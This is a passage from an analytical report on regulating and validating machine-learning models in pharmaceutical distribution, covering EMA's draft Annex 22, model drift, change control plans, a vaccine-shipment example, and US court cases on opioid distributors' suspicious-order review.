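Under draft Annex 22, critical manufacturing work could not use self-updating models, models whose answers can vary for the same input, or generative AI. Industry bodies asked for more flexibility, and EMA is reconsidering.

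### What counts as frozen

Suppose the excursion model goes live in January. If software adjusts the model's parameters every night using that day's decisions, the model learns continuously, and by March the distributor is using a version nobody has tested. If the distributor instead collects new cases until June, then trains, tests and swaps in a new version, each version is frozen while in use. If the distributor changes carriers in April but leaves the model alone, the model's test results may no longer apply.

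Only the nightly updates would break the draft's rule. PIC/S defines a static model as one whose parameters "have been finally set", and a company can set them again for each new version. An ISPE article likewise classes a design as static if people verify each new version before it goes into use, and as dynamic if the model adapts automatically.

Freezing a model's parameters does not always make its output repeatable. A frozen large language model can still answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. An excursion model that predicts a 3% risk every time it is given the same record is deterministic, even though its output is a probability.

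A company may also believe a model is frozen when it isn't. Drapeau points out that a vendor running the model on its own servers can change the parameters, the built-in instructions or the safety filters on its own schedule. If the model is deterministic, a distributor can check for such changes by running the same 50 temperature records every morning and comparing the answers with stored ones. Any difference means that something has changed. A single different answer isn't proof of a change if the model's answers normally vary.

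### The case for allowing more models

In its consultation comments, ISPE (2025) asked for rules, instead of a ban, on how companies may use generative models, models that update themselves, and models that can give different outputs for the same input in critical work. It argued mainly that a ban would hold back innovation, which the European Commission's pharmaceutical strategy is meant to promote.

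ISPE also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree and the draft doesn't define the "direct impact" that makes a use critical. The objection has some merit in distribution, where an excursion model that only ranks shipments for full examination and one that releases them on its own could both count as critical, although an error in the second does far more harm.

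ISPE suggested other measures of performance for models that don't simply accept or reject, including the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for compromised, 0 for sound), so a perfect model scores 0. It is a poor safeguard when bad cases are rare. In the running example, a program that gave every shipment a 1% risk would get an excellent-looking score of 0.0099 but never single out a compromised shipment.

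Klimas argues in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a personal view on ISPE's blog, that companies should qualify such models as they qualify people, by regularly retesting them on cases with known answers. Inspectors who check vials by eye don't always reach the same verdict on the same vial, and manufacturers accept this because they regularly retest the inspectors on vials with known defects.

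Klimas argues partly that automated inspection already makes mistakes, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the draft allows deterministic models, which also make mistakes. The draft excludes models that can give different answers to the same input, and these create a separate problem. Suppose a model flags a certain compromised shipment in 90% of runs. If a hurried employee can run the record up to five times and stop at the first "pass", the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To prevent this, the software would have to keep the first answer and block repeats.

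A bad update also affects every shipment until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer may misjudge one day's 40 shipments. Klimas concedes that AI can fail more abruptly and systematically than people do, and accepts that irreversible batch release might stay off limits for models with varying output. The closest equivalent in distribution is automatic release of a vaccine shipment, so even Klimas, who advocates wider use, gives little support to using a varying-output model there.

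Few companies seem to need the wider permission yet. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the global association of research-based drug companies, calls the draft restrictive but reports that most current manufacturing applications use locked algorithms. It describes autonomous learning as a potential future strength.

### What EMA is reconsidering

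The draft gives no reasons for its exclusions. Drapeau offers the most convincing one, which is that a validation result stays useful only if the system in use is closely enough connected to the one the company tested. Variation alone doesn't break that connection, since drug makers routinely validate variable biological assays. But the connection is much harder to show when the answers vary, the company can't inspect the training data and a vendor can alter the model.

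Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors working group, described the possible change in an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). The drafting group is considering whether to base the text less on whether a model is deterministic and more on how it affects product quality and patients, and on how companies can reduce the risk.

EMA's questions for its June 2026 workshop show what would have to be settled before a model could change in use. EMA asked how to validate an adaptive model, and how guardrails (controls that block or contain bad output) can stay effective when the model is retrained or drifts. It also asked about high-risk areas with "low detectability of deficiencies but a high impact on the patient", a description that fits a missed excursion. Finally, it asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of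 guardrails and oversight would be enough.

The agenda for the EMA workshop listed speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics. EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies in Europe, was listed to lead the one on adaptive models. EMA had asked the leads to report where experts disagreed, but the workshop was still a better source of information about what industry wants than of independent evidence that adaptive models are safe.

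### How models age

Models often get worse with time. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested them at increasing intervals after training. The models degraded in 91% of cases. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Retraining on a fixed schedule suits gradual decline better than abrupt failure.

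A model that has aged may only need its probabilities corrected. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) reports on seven models built on US veterans' hospital records and followed for nine years. All seven remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, especially the regression models. An excursion model that aged this way would still rank the riskiest shipments highest, but the threshold in a rule such as "release below 1%" would no longer correspond to the same actual risk as at approval. Correcting the probabilities is a smaller change than retraining the model, though the distributor would still have to test it.

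*Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (Zanotti, 2025) compared ten machine-learning and deep-learning methods for forecasting demand on two large retail datasets. The models were global, meaning they learned from the sales of many products at once, and retraining schedules ranged from every new observation to never. Retraining less often kept accuracy about the same and reduced the computing required. This suggests that a forecasting model can stay useful without constant updating. But a medicines wholesaler may face more abrupt changes in demand than a retailer, for instance when a hospital tender moves to a competitor or a rival product is recalled.

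Temperature and shelf-life models have much less evidence behind them. The apple cold-room experiment described earlier lasted under four weeks, so it can't show how the model would perform in another season. In the simulated milk study, the neural network's correction made the estimate worse on the one temperature profile kept out of training. This is limited evidence, but it is a reason for caution when using a learned correction on a new lane.

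### When retraining makes a model worse

Updating a model helps only if the new data are right. In the earlier stock-out example, the regular updates lowered the forecast, and a frozen forecast would have served pharmacies better.

An excursion model that learned from daily decisions would have a similar problem. Whenever a compromised shipment was wrongly released, the system would record it as sound, and the model would learn from that record. If most of these shipments had frozen on the same winter lane, the model would increasingly predict that freezing there is harmless.

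Testing each new version also takes many cases. If each monthly version needed a fresh set of 59 compromised shipments to show 95% sensitivity, the distributor would need 708 a year, and it has only 100. Reusing the same cases reduces the number needed, but developers gradually learn what passes. Frequent retraining is easiest to check for a demand forecaster, because new sales figures arrive every week, and its errors are also usually the easiest to correct.

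### Approving an update before it is needed

A middle course is to agree in advance on how a model may change. The best-developed version is the predetermined change control plan for medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. The first part describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it against fixed criteria and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

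The idea has spread beyond the US. The MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, has published a report from a simulation workshop on these plans, according to RAPS. Those plans are also for devices.

Drug manufacturers have a comparable tool, the post-approval change management plan, for changing how they make a product. IFPMA suggests that such plans could set performance criteria for updated algorithms. Cuddy told O'Connell that revised EU rules now give these plans a legal basis, but he was talking about changes to medicines, not models.

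Neither arrangement covers distribution software. A wholesaler's excursion model is not a medical device, and the wholesaler doesn't hold the marketing authorisation that a manufacturer would attach its plan to. The wholesaler can still write a plan and have the Responsible Person approve it, but no regulator will have agreed to it beforehand. The EU distribution guidelines also call for renewed validation after significant changes, so the plan can specify how to retest the model but can't replace the retest.

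### A new box on two lanes

Suppose the distributor in the running example has such a plan for its excursion model. The plan allows retraining for new packaging but no change to the inputs or to what the verdict means. For each type of box, any version must miss no more than 1 of 93 compromised test shipments, which shows at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence. It must also stay within a limit on false alarms.

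In May the supplier introduces a lighter box on two lanes, which carry 3,000 shipments a year. In the old box, the vials took about three hours to warm up after the air around them did, so the model learned that a two-hour temperature peak rarely does harm. In the new box they take one hour. The logger measures the air, so the same temperature record can now come from a shipment whose vaccine is ruined.

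The model is not approved for shipments in the new box until the tests are finished. Until then, staff judge these shipments using the manufacturer's time-out-of-range allowance. There are about 12 a day, and each takes 6 minutes. Meanwhile, the distributor stages excursions with the new box in a climate chamber and has a laboratory test the product. It sets aside 93 compromised cases for testing and gives the developers a separate set for training. It tests the current version of the model first and retrains only if that version fails.

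| | Misses among 93 cases, old box | Misses among 93 cases, new box |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1 | 9 |
| Retrained version | 4 | 1 |

The current version catches about 90% of compromised shipments in the new box. With 30 compromised shipments a year on these lanes, it would miss about 3, compared with 1.5 at the required sensitivity. The plan set the limit before anyone saw the result because a manager might otherwise be tempted to accept that difference.

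The retrained version passes the test for the new box but fails the one for the old box. The three extra misses could be due to chance, since even a version with 99% sensitivity on both boxes would fail at least one of the two tests about 42% of the time. But the plan requires a new version to pass the test for a box before it is used there, so the distributor uses the retrained version for the new box and keeps the current one for the old box. If the plan hadn't allowed for it, using two versions would need separate approval as an ordinary change.

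The packaging code now determines which model version processes each record. If the supplier changes the box again but keeps the code, the wrong version may assess the shipment, so someone has to compare deliveries of empty boxes with the approved design.

The plan also needs a fallback in case the retrained model starts to fail. The usual fallback is to restore the previous version, but that version has already failed on the new box. Staff would have to judge those shipments again, so the distributor must keep people trained to do so.

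If the current version had missed only one case with the new box, there would have been no reason to retrain it. Evidence for a self-updating model would have to come from a harder comparison. A distributor could run a frozen version, a version retrained and retested every quarter, and a self-updating version silently on the same shipments for at least a year, including a change of box or carrier. A laboratory would test enough of the product to count each version's misses. Telling 95% sensitivity from 90% reliably takes around 430 compromised shipments per version, or fewer if all three are tested on the same ones. The weeks between the change and the next retest would be the most informative. If the self-updating version caught clearly more compromised shipments then and did no worse on the old lanes, industry would have a strong argument for allowing it. If holding the affected shipments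 for staff prevented the same misses, the distributor could keep its model frozen and accept a few weeks' extra work.

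## What happened when drug distributors combined order screening with human review

There is a long record of how employees handle flagged orders, although no trial has measured how well reviewers catch wrong temperature predictions. For years, US distributors of opioids and other controlled drugs have used software that holds unusual orders until an employee decides what to do with them. Courts and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces controlled-drug laws, have examined some of those employees' files.

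The software mostly used thresholds and simple statistics, not machine learning, so the record doesn't show how accurate a predictive model would be. It is still useful evidence about human review, because a person has to do the same work on a held order whether a fixed limit or a neural network flagged it. It also covers years of ordinary business, with customers waiting and sales at stake, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce. But most of these cases came to light because DEA suspected a problem, so they can't show how often review fails across the industry.

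### The rule and the choice after a flag

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires distributors to "design and operate a system" that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA when they discover them. Suspicious orders include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Congress wrote the reporting duty into statute in 2018.

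When the system flags an order, the distributor can report it and refuse to ship it without investigating. To ship the order, it must investigate first. It can ship without a report only if it resolves everything that made the order suspicious. It may also ship an order it has already reported if its inquiries show that diversion is unlikely.

DEA combines reports from the whole supply chain. One distributor's report about a pharmacy may mean little, but reports from four distributors about the same pharmacy in one month would be hard to dismiss. If an employee refuses a suspicious order without reporting it, the tablets aren't shipped, but DEA doesn't get the evidence.

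### Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters Pharmaceutical sold medicines to pharmacies across the US. In 2008 the DEA accused it of failing to report suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. The company settled in 2009, paid $500,000 and promised a system to detect such orders. Judge Pillard's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), describes what happened next.

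For each controlled drug, the software set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total in the previous six months. It held the latest order if the pharmacy went over that limit in any 30-day period, ordered more often than in any of those months, or ordered at an unusual time.

An employee then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. The employee also had to get a utilisation report (a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month) and read the pharmacy's whole file, including site-visit notes. Masters could ship the order only if it fitted the utilisation report and the file was consistent with a legitimate business.

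Employees often skipped the required step that should have made their review strong, which was collecting evidence that the software didn't have. They deleted some held orders and cut others down to a normal-looking size, then filled the smaller orders without telling DEA. They released other held orders unchanged, in many cases with no record that anyone had phoned the pharmacy.

When employees did call a pharmacy, they tended to accept its explanation. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone, a strong opioid, because it served two small nursing homes. Nobody recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors would prescribe such a strong drug. Some employees approved orders on the grounds that they were within the pharmacy's limit, although the software had held those orders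 for exceeding it. Others noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but still didn't report it.

Masters argued that a hold meant only that an order might be suspicious, and that an order became suspicious once an employee had investigated and said so. The administrative judge who first heard the case similarly thought Masters had to report an order only if its staff found diversion likely. DEA's acting head disagreed because suspicion requires far less evidence than a finding that something is likely.

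In June 2017, the appeals court upheld DEA's decision to revoke the registration Masters needed to sell controlled drugs. Under the ruling, DEA could treat every held order as suspicious unless staff had dispelled the suspicion. To do that under a procedure like Masters', staff had to record the customer's explanation, check it, look further if it conflicted with other information, and resolve every warning sign. DEA could also treat a missing record as evidence that an employee had never called the customer.

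The court also agreed that size, frequency and pattern are only examples of what makes an order suspicious. At one pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85% of controlled-drug prescriptions. Another pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was unclear how the pharmacy could make an honest profit. An order from such a pharmacy could be suspicious even if its size was normal, and software that checks only quantities would miss it.

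Testing the system before use would not have revealed these failures. DEA investigators looked at it in August 2009, when it was a few days old, and told Masters that its procedures could be effective "if properly implemented". Masters later argued that DEA's silence after the visit had led the company to believe it was complying. The court rejected this argument, partly because the employees had no track record to judge at the time.

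These employees dismissed the software's warnings too easily. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust software too much. In the earlier warehouse calculation based on the pharmacist trial, most of the bad shipments also went out because a reviewer overruled a correct flag.

### Morris & Dickson

Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor, sent DEA three suspicious-order reports between January 2014 and May 2018. DEA alleged that the company shipped about 7,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and almost 5,000 of hydrocodone, both opioids, over roughly the same period.

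The reports contained little information. According to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), one described a pharmacy that had ordered 60 cartons of morphine syringes after buying one carton in the previous four months, but it didn't include whether the company had filled the order. Another gave no facts about the order.

The company said it kept no record once an employee had cleared a possibly suspicious order. It then argued that the government had no evidence that the company had failed to dispel suspicion. DEA called this argument circular, because the missing records were the reason nobody could tell whether the company had dispelled it.

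Morris & Dickson also had useful information that its staff did not apply to individual orders. An outside service sent it reports on what each pharmacy dispensed, including the share of controlled drugs, the share of customers who paid cash, and prescriptions that combined an opioid, a sedative and a muscle relaxant, a mix popular with people who misuse drugs. The service rated one pharmacy "high risk". Customers there paid cash for 18% to 41% of controlled-drug prescriptions, and the number of oxycodone doses it dispensed rose 29% in 14 months. Morris & Dickson reported none of that pharmacy's orders.

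Some employees noticed problems. In December 2017, one wrote "Too much cash, too much growth" about a pharmacy and planned to have a colleague warn the customer and restrict sales if nothing improved. DEA found no record of an investigation and no report. In another case, an employee persuaded a pharmacy to return an unusually large hydrocodone order. A dispensing report from five months earlier had listed other warning signs about that pharmacy, but DEA couldn't tell whether the employee knew of them.

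DEA's expert initially set the cut-off for unusually large orders too low. It should have been the 75th percentile plus three times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but the expert added three times the range to the median instead. If the middle half of a pharmacy's orders were between 100 and 200 tablets, with a median of 150, the correct cut-off would be 200 + 3 × 100 = 500 tablets. The expert's method would give 150 + 3 × 100 = 450, so orders between 450 and 500 would be wrongly counted as outliers. The company's expert found the error and DEA's expert corrected it. DEA considered the remaining disputes between the experts largely irrelevant to its decision, which relied on the unresolved warning signs.

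DEA suspended the company's registrations in May 2018 but withdrew the suspension about two weeks later, after the company obtained a temporary court order against it. The case went to a hearing in 2019, and DEA issued its final decision in May 2023. By then the company had admitted that its three reports were insufficient and had hired consultants to improve its system. DEA still found "long-term, egregious failures" and concluded that the company had not shown it should keep its registrations. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $19 million in a settlement with DEA, and it stayed in business.

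### How the three largest distributors set their limits

AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson distribute about 90% of US opioids. Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued them in 2017 for contributing to the local opioid epidemic. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, Judge Keenan (2025) described how each company calculated its limits at the time. The table applies these formulas, and the one Masters used, to an invented pharmacy that has averaged 10,000 tablets of a drug a month, with a peak of 12,000.

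| Distributor | Monthly limit | Limit for this pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | Highest month of the past six | 12,000 |
| AmerisourceBergen | Three times its average over the past four months | 30,000 |
| Cardinal Health | Four times the average for pharmacies of its size | 40,000, if it is typical for its size |
| McKesson | A multiple of its own past average | Depends on the multiple |

A limit based on a pharmacy's own orders rises as the pharmacy orders more. If AmerisourceBergen's formula were recalculated every month and no other control intervened, a pharmacy could order just under 30,000 tablets in the first month, 45,000 in the second, 71,000 in the third and 117,000 in the fourth without being flagged. A pharmacy whose orders grew by 20% a month would never reach its limit, even though it would be ordering almost nine times as much after a year. The companies also had other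 controls, such as site visits and checks on new customers.

Distributors also raised limits by hand. According to Keenan, AmerisourceBergen and Cardinal often did so when a pharmacy was about to exceed its limit. One AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies when they were getting close and let them request an increase, to avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. Some McKesson employees said the company followed set procedures before approving an increase, but others called increases "almost automatic". McKesson tightened its process by 2013 and then changed limits less often.

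Few of the orders that exceeded a limit led to a report. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 such orders from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16, about 2%. Most flags may be false alarms, so clearing most of them doesn't prove that the review was bad. But the pharmacy averaged about 13 flagged orders a month, and a reviewer who looked at them together would have had good reason to question its business, even if each order had a plausible explanation.

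Courts have disagreed about what this evidence proves. In 2022 the trial judge, David Faber, found that the three companies had blocked every order they identified as suspicious, and ruled in their favour. The appeals court overturned the judgment in October 2025 because he had misunderstood the companies' duties, which include examining individual orders for signs of diversion (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). How distributors raised their thresholds is also relevant to whether they broke the rules, according to the legal commentary site Regulatory Oversight (2025).

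Faber ruled for the companies again in November 2026. He found that the county had failed to prove that opioids were diverted while under the distributors' control (Varona, 2026, *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*). He said the plaintiffs' case was essentially that the volume was unreasonable in itself (quoted in Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). Faber was deciding whether the companies had caused a public nuisance, so his ruling doesn't settle how well their employees reviewed orders.

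### The government's case against AmerisourceBergen

The US Justice Department separately sued AmerisourceBergen and two subsidiaries in December 2022, alleging that they failed to report hundreds of thousands of suspicious orders over nearly a decade. CNN's *Justice Department sues pharmaceutical company for allegedly failing to report suspicious opioid* (2022) reports the allegation that the company deliberately changed its system to flag fewer orders and often did not report even the ones it flagged. The department also claims that the company spent more on taxis and office supplies in one year than on monitoring orders, according to WTOP News' *DOJ sues pharma giant for allegedly helping to fuel the opioid epidemic* (2022).

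Stockholders made a similar claim in a lawsuit. According to a summary by the law firm BLB&G, they alleged that new criteria led the company to flag fewer than 0.1% of its orders.

The company replied that the Justice Department had picked five pharmacies out of tens of thousands. It said it had given DEA a great deal of information about the five and had stopped supplying four of them before DEA took any enforcement action. Two of the five still had their DEA registrations at the time.

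No verdict or settlement in the Justice Department's case appears to have been reported by late 2026, so these claims remain allegations. If the government proves that the company changed its criteria to flag fewer orders, the case will be the clearest example of a distributor weakening its screen before orders reached human reviewers.

### Why reviewers let orders through

Investigating a held order properly takes time, and a sensitive screen holds many legitimate orders. Suppose an honest pharmacy's monthly orders for a drug vary only by chance. The latest month then has a 1 in 7 chance of being the highest of the last seven, so under Masters' formula the pharmacy will exceed its limit for that drug about 1.7 times a year. A distributor with 1,000 such pharmacies, each buying ten controlled drugs, would have about 17,000 false alarms a year. Investigating each one for an hour would keep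 around ten people busy full-time.

A manager can deal with this workload by hiring people, improving the screen or raising the limits. Raising the limits is the cheapest option, and it looks like an improvement if the dashboard shows only the number of open flags. It may be justified if the flags it removes are false alarms, which a distributor can check by investigating a sample of them before raising the limits.

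Reviewers also face pressure to protect sales. A pharmacy will complain the same day if its order is delayed, but an employee who releases a diverted order may never hear about it. The clearest allegation concerns a retailer rather than a distributor. According to the Justice Department text in Tulsa Today's *Walmart Illegal Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), Walmart's own pharmacists sent its compliance team thousands of forms about prescriptions they had refused to fill. A director on that team allegedly wrote that driving sales was a far better use of managers' time than analysing the forms. In August 2026, Walmart agreed to pay $50 million, with no finding of liability.

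When reviewers don't record why they released a flagged order, the next reviewer has to start again, and a pharmacy can use the same excuse every month. A written record of why the order was considered safe and who confirmed it lets a supervisor compare that reason with the pharmacy's later explanations. Without these records, the distributor also can't tell whether it reports few orders because its customers are honest or because its reviewers aren't investigating.

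### The distributors' reply

Distributors argue that the rule was vague, and they have a point. DEA never prescribed or endorsed a formula for the limits. The three largest companies showed the agency their monitoring programmes, and it did not object to the designs. In the West Virginia trial, a former DEA investigator proposed six alternative formulas, and the judge found none convincing. In the Morris & Dickson case, witnesses disagreed about what share of controlled drugs should count as a warning sign. One suggested 15% of prescriptions, and another described a system that checked for customers approaching 20%.

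The rule was much clearer about what to do once the system had flagged an order. DEA wrote to distributors in 2006 and 2007 about their duties to report suspicious orders and investigate before shipping, and one letter gave 14 examples of suspicious customer behaviour. Masters had also written its own procedure, so its employees didn't need a more precise regulation to know they should call the pharmacy and verify the answer.

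Another defence is that distributors see what a pharmacy orders but not what it dispenses or to whom. This does limit them, and Morris & Dickson's statistical expert testified that the warning signs were visible in dispensing data, not in orders. But both companies had ways to get dispensing data, which would have helped only if someone had used it when judging an order. Masters could ask its customers for utilisation reports, and Morris & Dickson was already getting dispensing reports from an outside service.

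Dispensing data can be wrong too. Two of Morris & Dickson's witnesses said the service's checks on prescribers' registrations were unreliable. Pharmacies may also lie. One told Masters that 30% of the prescriptions it filled were for controlled drugs, but its own utilisation report showed nearly 70%.

Stricter screening can also harm patients. In Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling*, a Cencora spokesperson said that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying necessary medicines and preventing diversion. Because holding an order can delay treatment, distributors have good reason to investigate held orders quickly.

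### Would machine learning do better?

A model could combine order sizes with cash payments, drug combinations and how far patients live from the pharmacy, and might produce fewer false alarms than a fixed limit. Its developers would still have to choose between missing more diversion and accusing more honest pharmacies. Researchers at Washington University built a detection algorithm and accepted more missed cases to avoid false accusations.

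As with shipments, whether that choice is sensible depends on what happens when the model flags a pharmacy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pharmacies are diverting drugs, and a distributor can run the same model at two settings.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting pharmacies flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Honest pharmacies flagged | 5 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 55% | 15% |

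If the distributor cuts off every pharmacy it flags, the cautious setting is easier to defend, because the sensitive one would stop supplies to 50 honest pharmacies and their patients. If a flag only leads to an investigation, the sensitive setting finds three more diverting pharmacies but requires 48 more investigations. The distributor then needs enough staff to investigate all 59 pharmacies. Otherwise, its employees may release orders that the screen was right to hold, as happened at Masters.

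No distributor appears to have published measured results for a machine-learning screen of this kind. They would be hard to get because nobody knows the true number of diverted orders. As with shipments, past decisions would make poor training data, since a model trained on Morris & Dickson's three reports would flag almost no orders as suspicious. A distributor could instead use as its bad cases the pharmacies that later lost their registrations. These cases are more reliable, but they include only diversion that somebody caught, so the model would be best at finding pharmacies that resemble those already caught.
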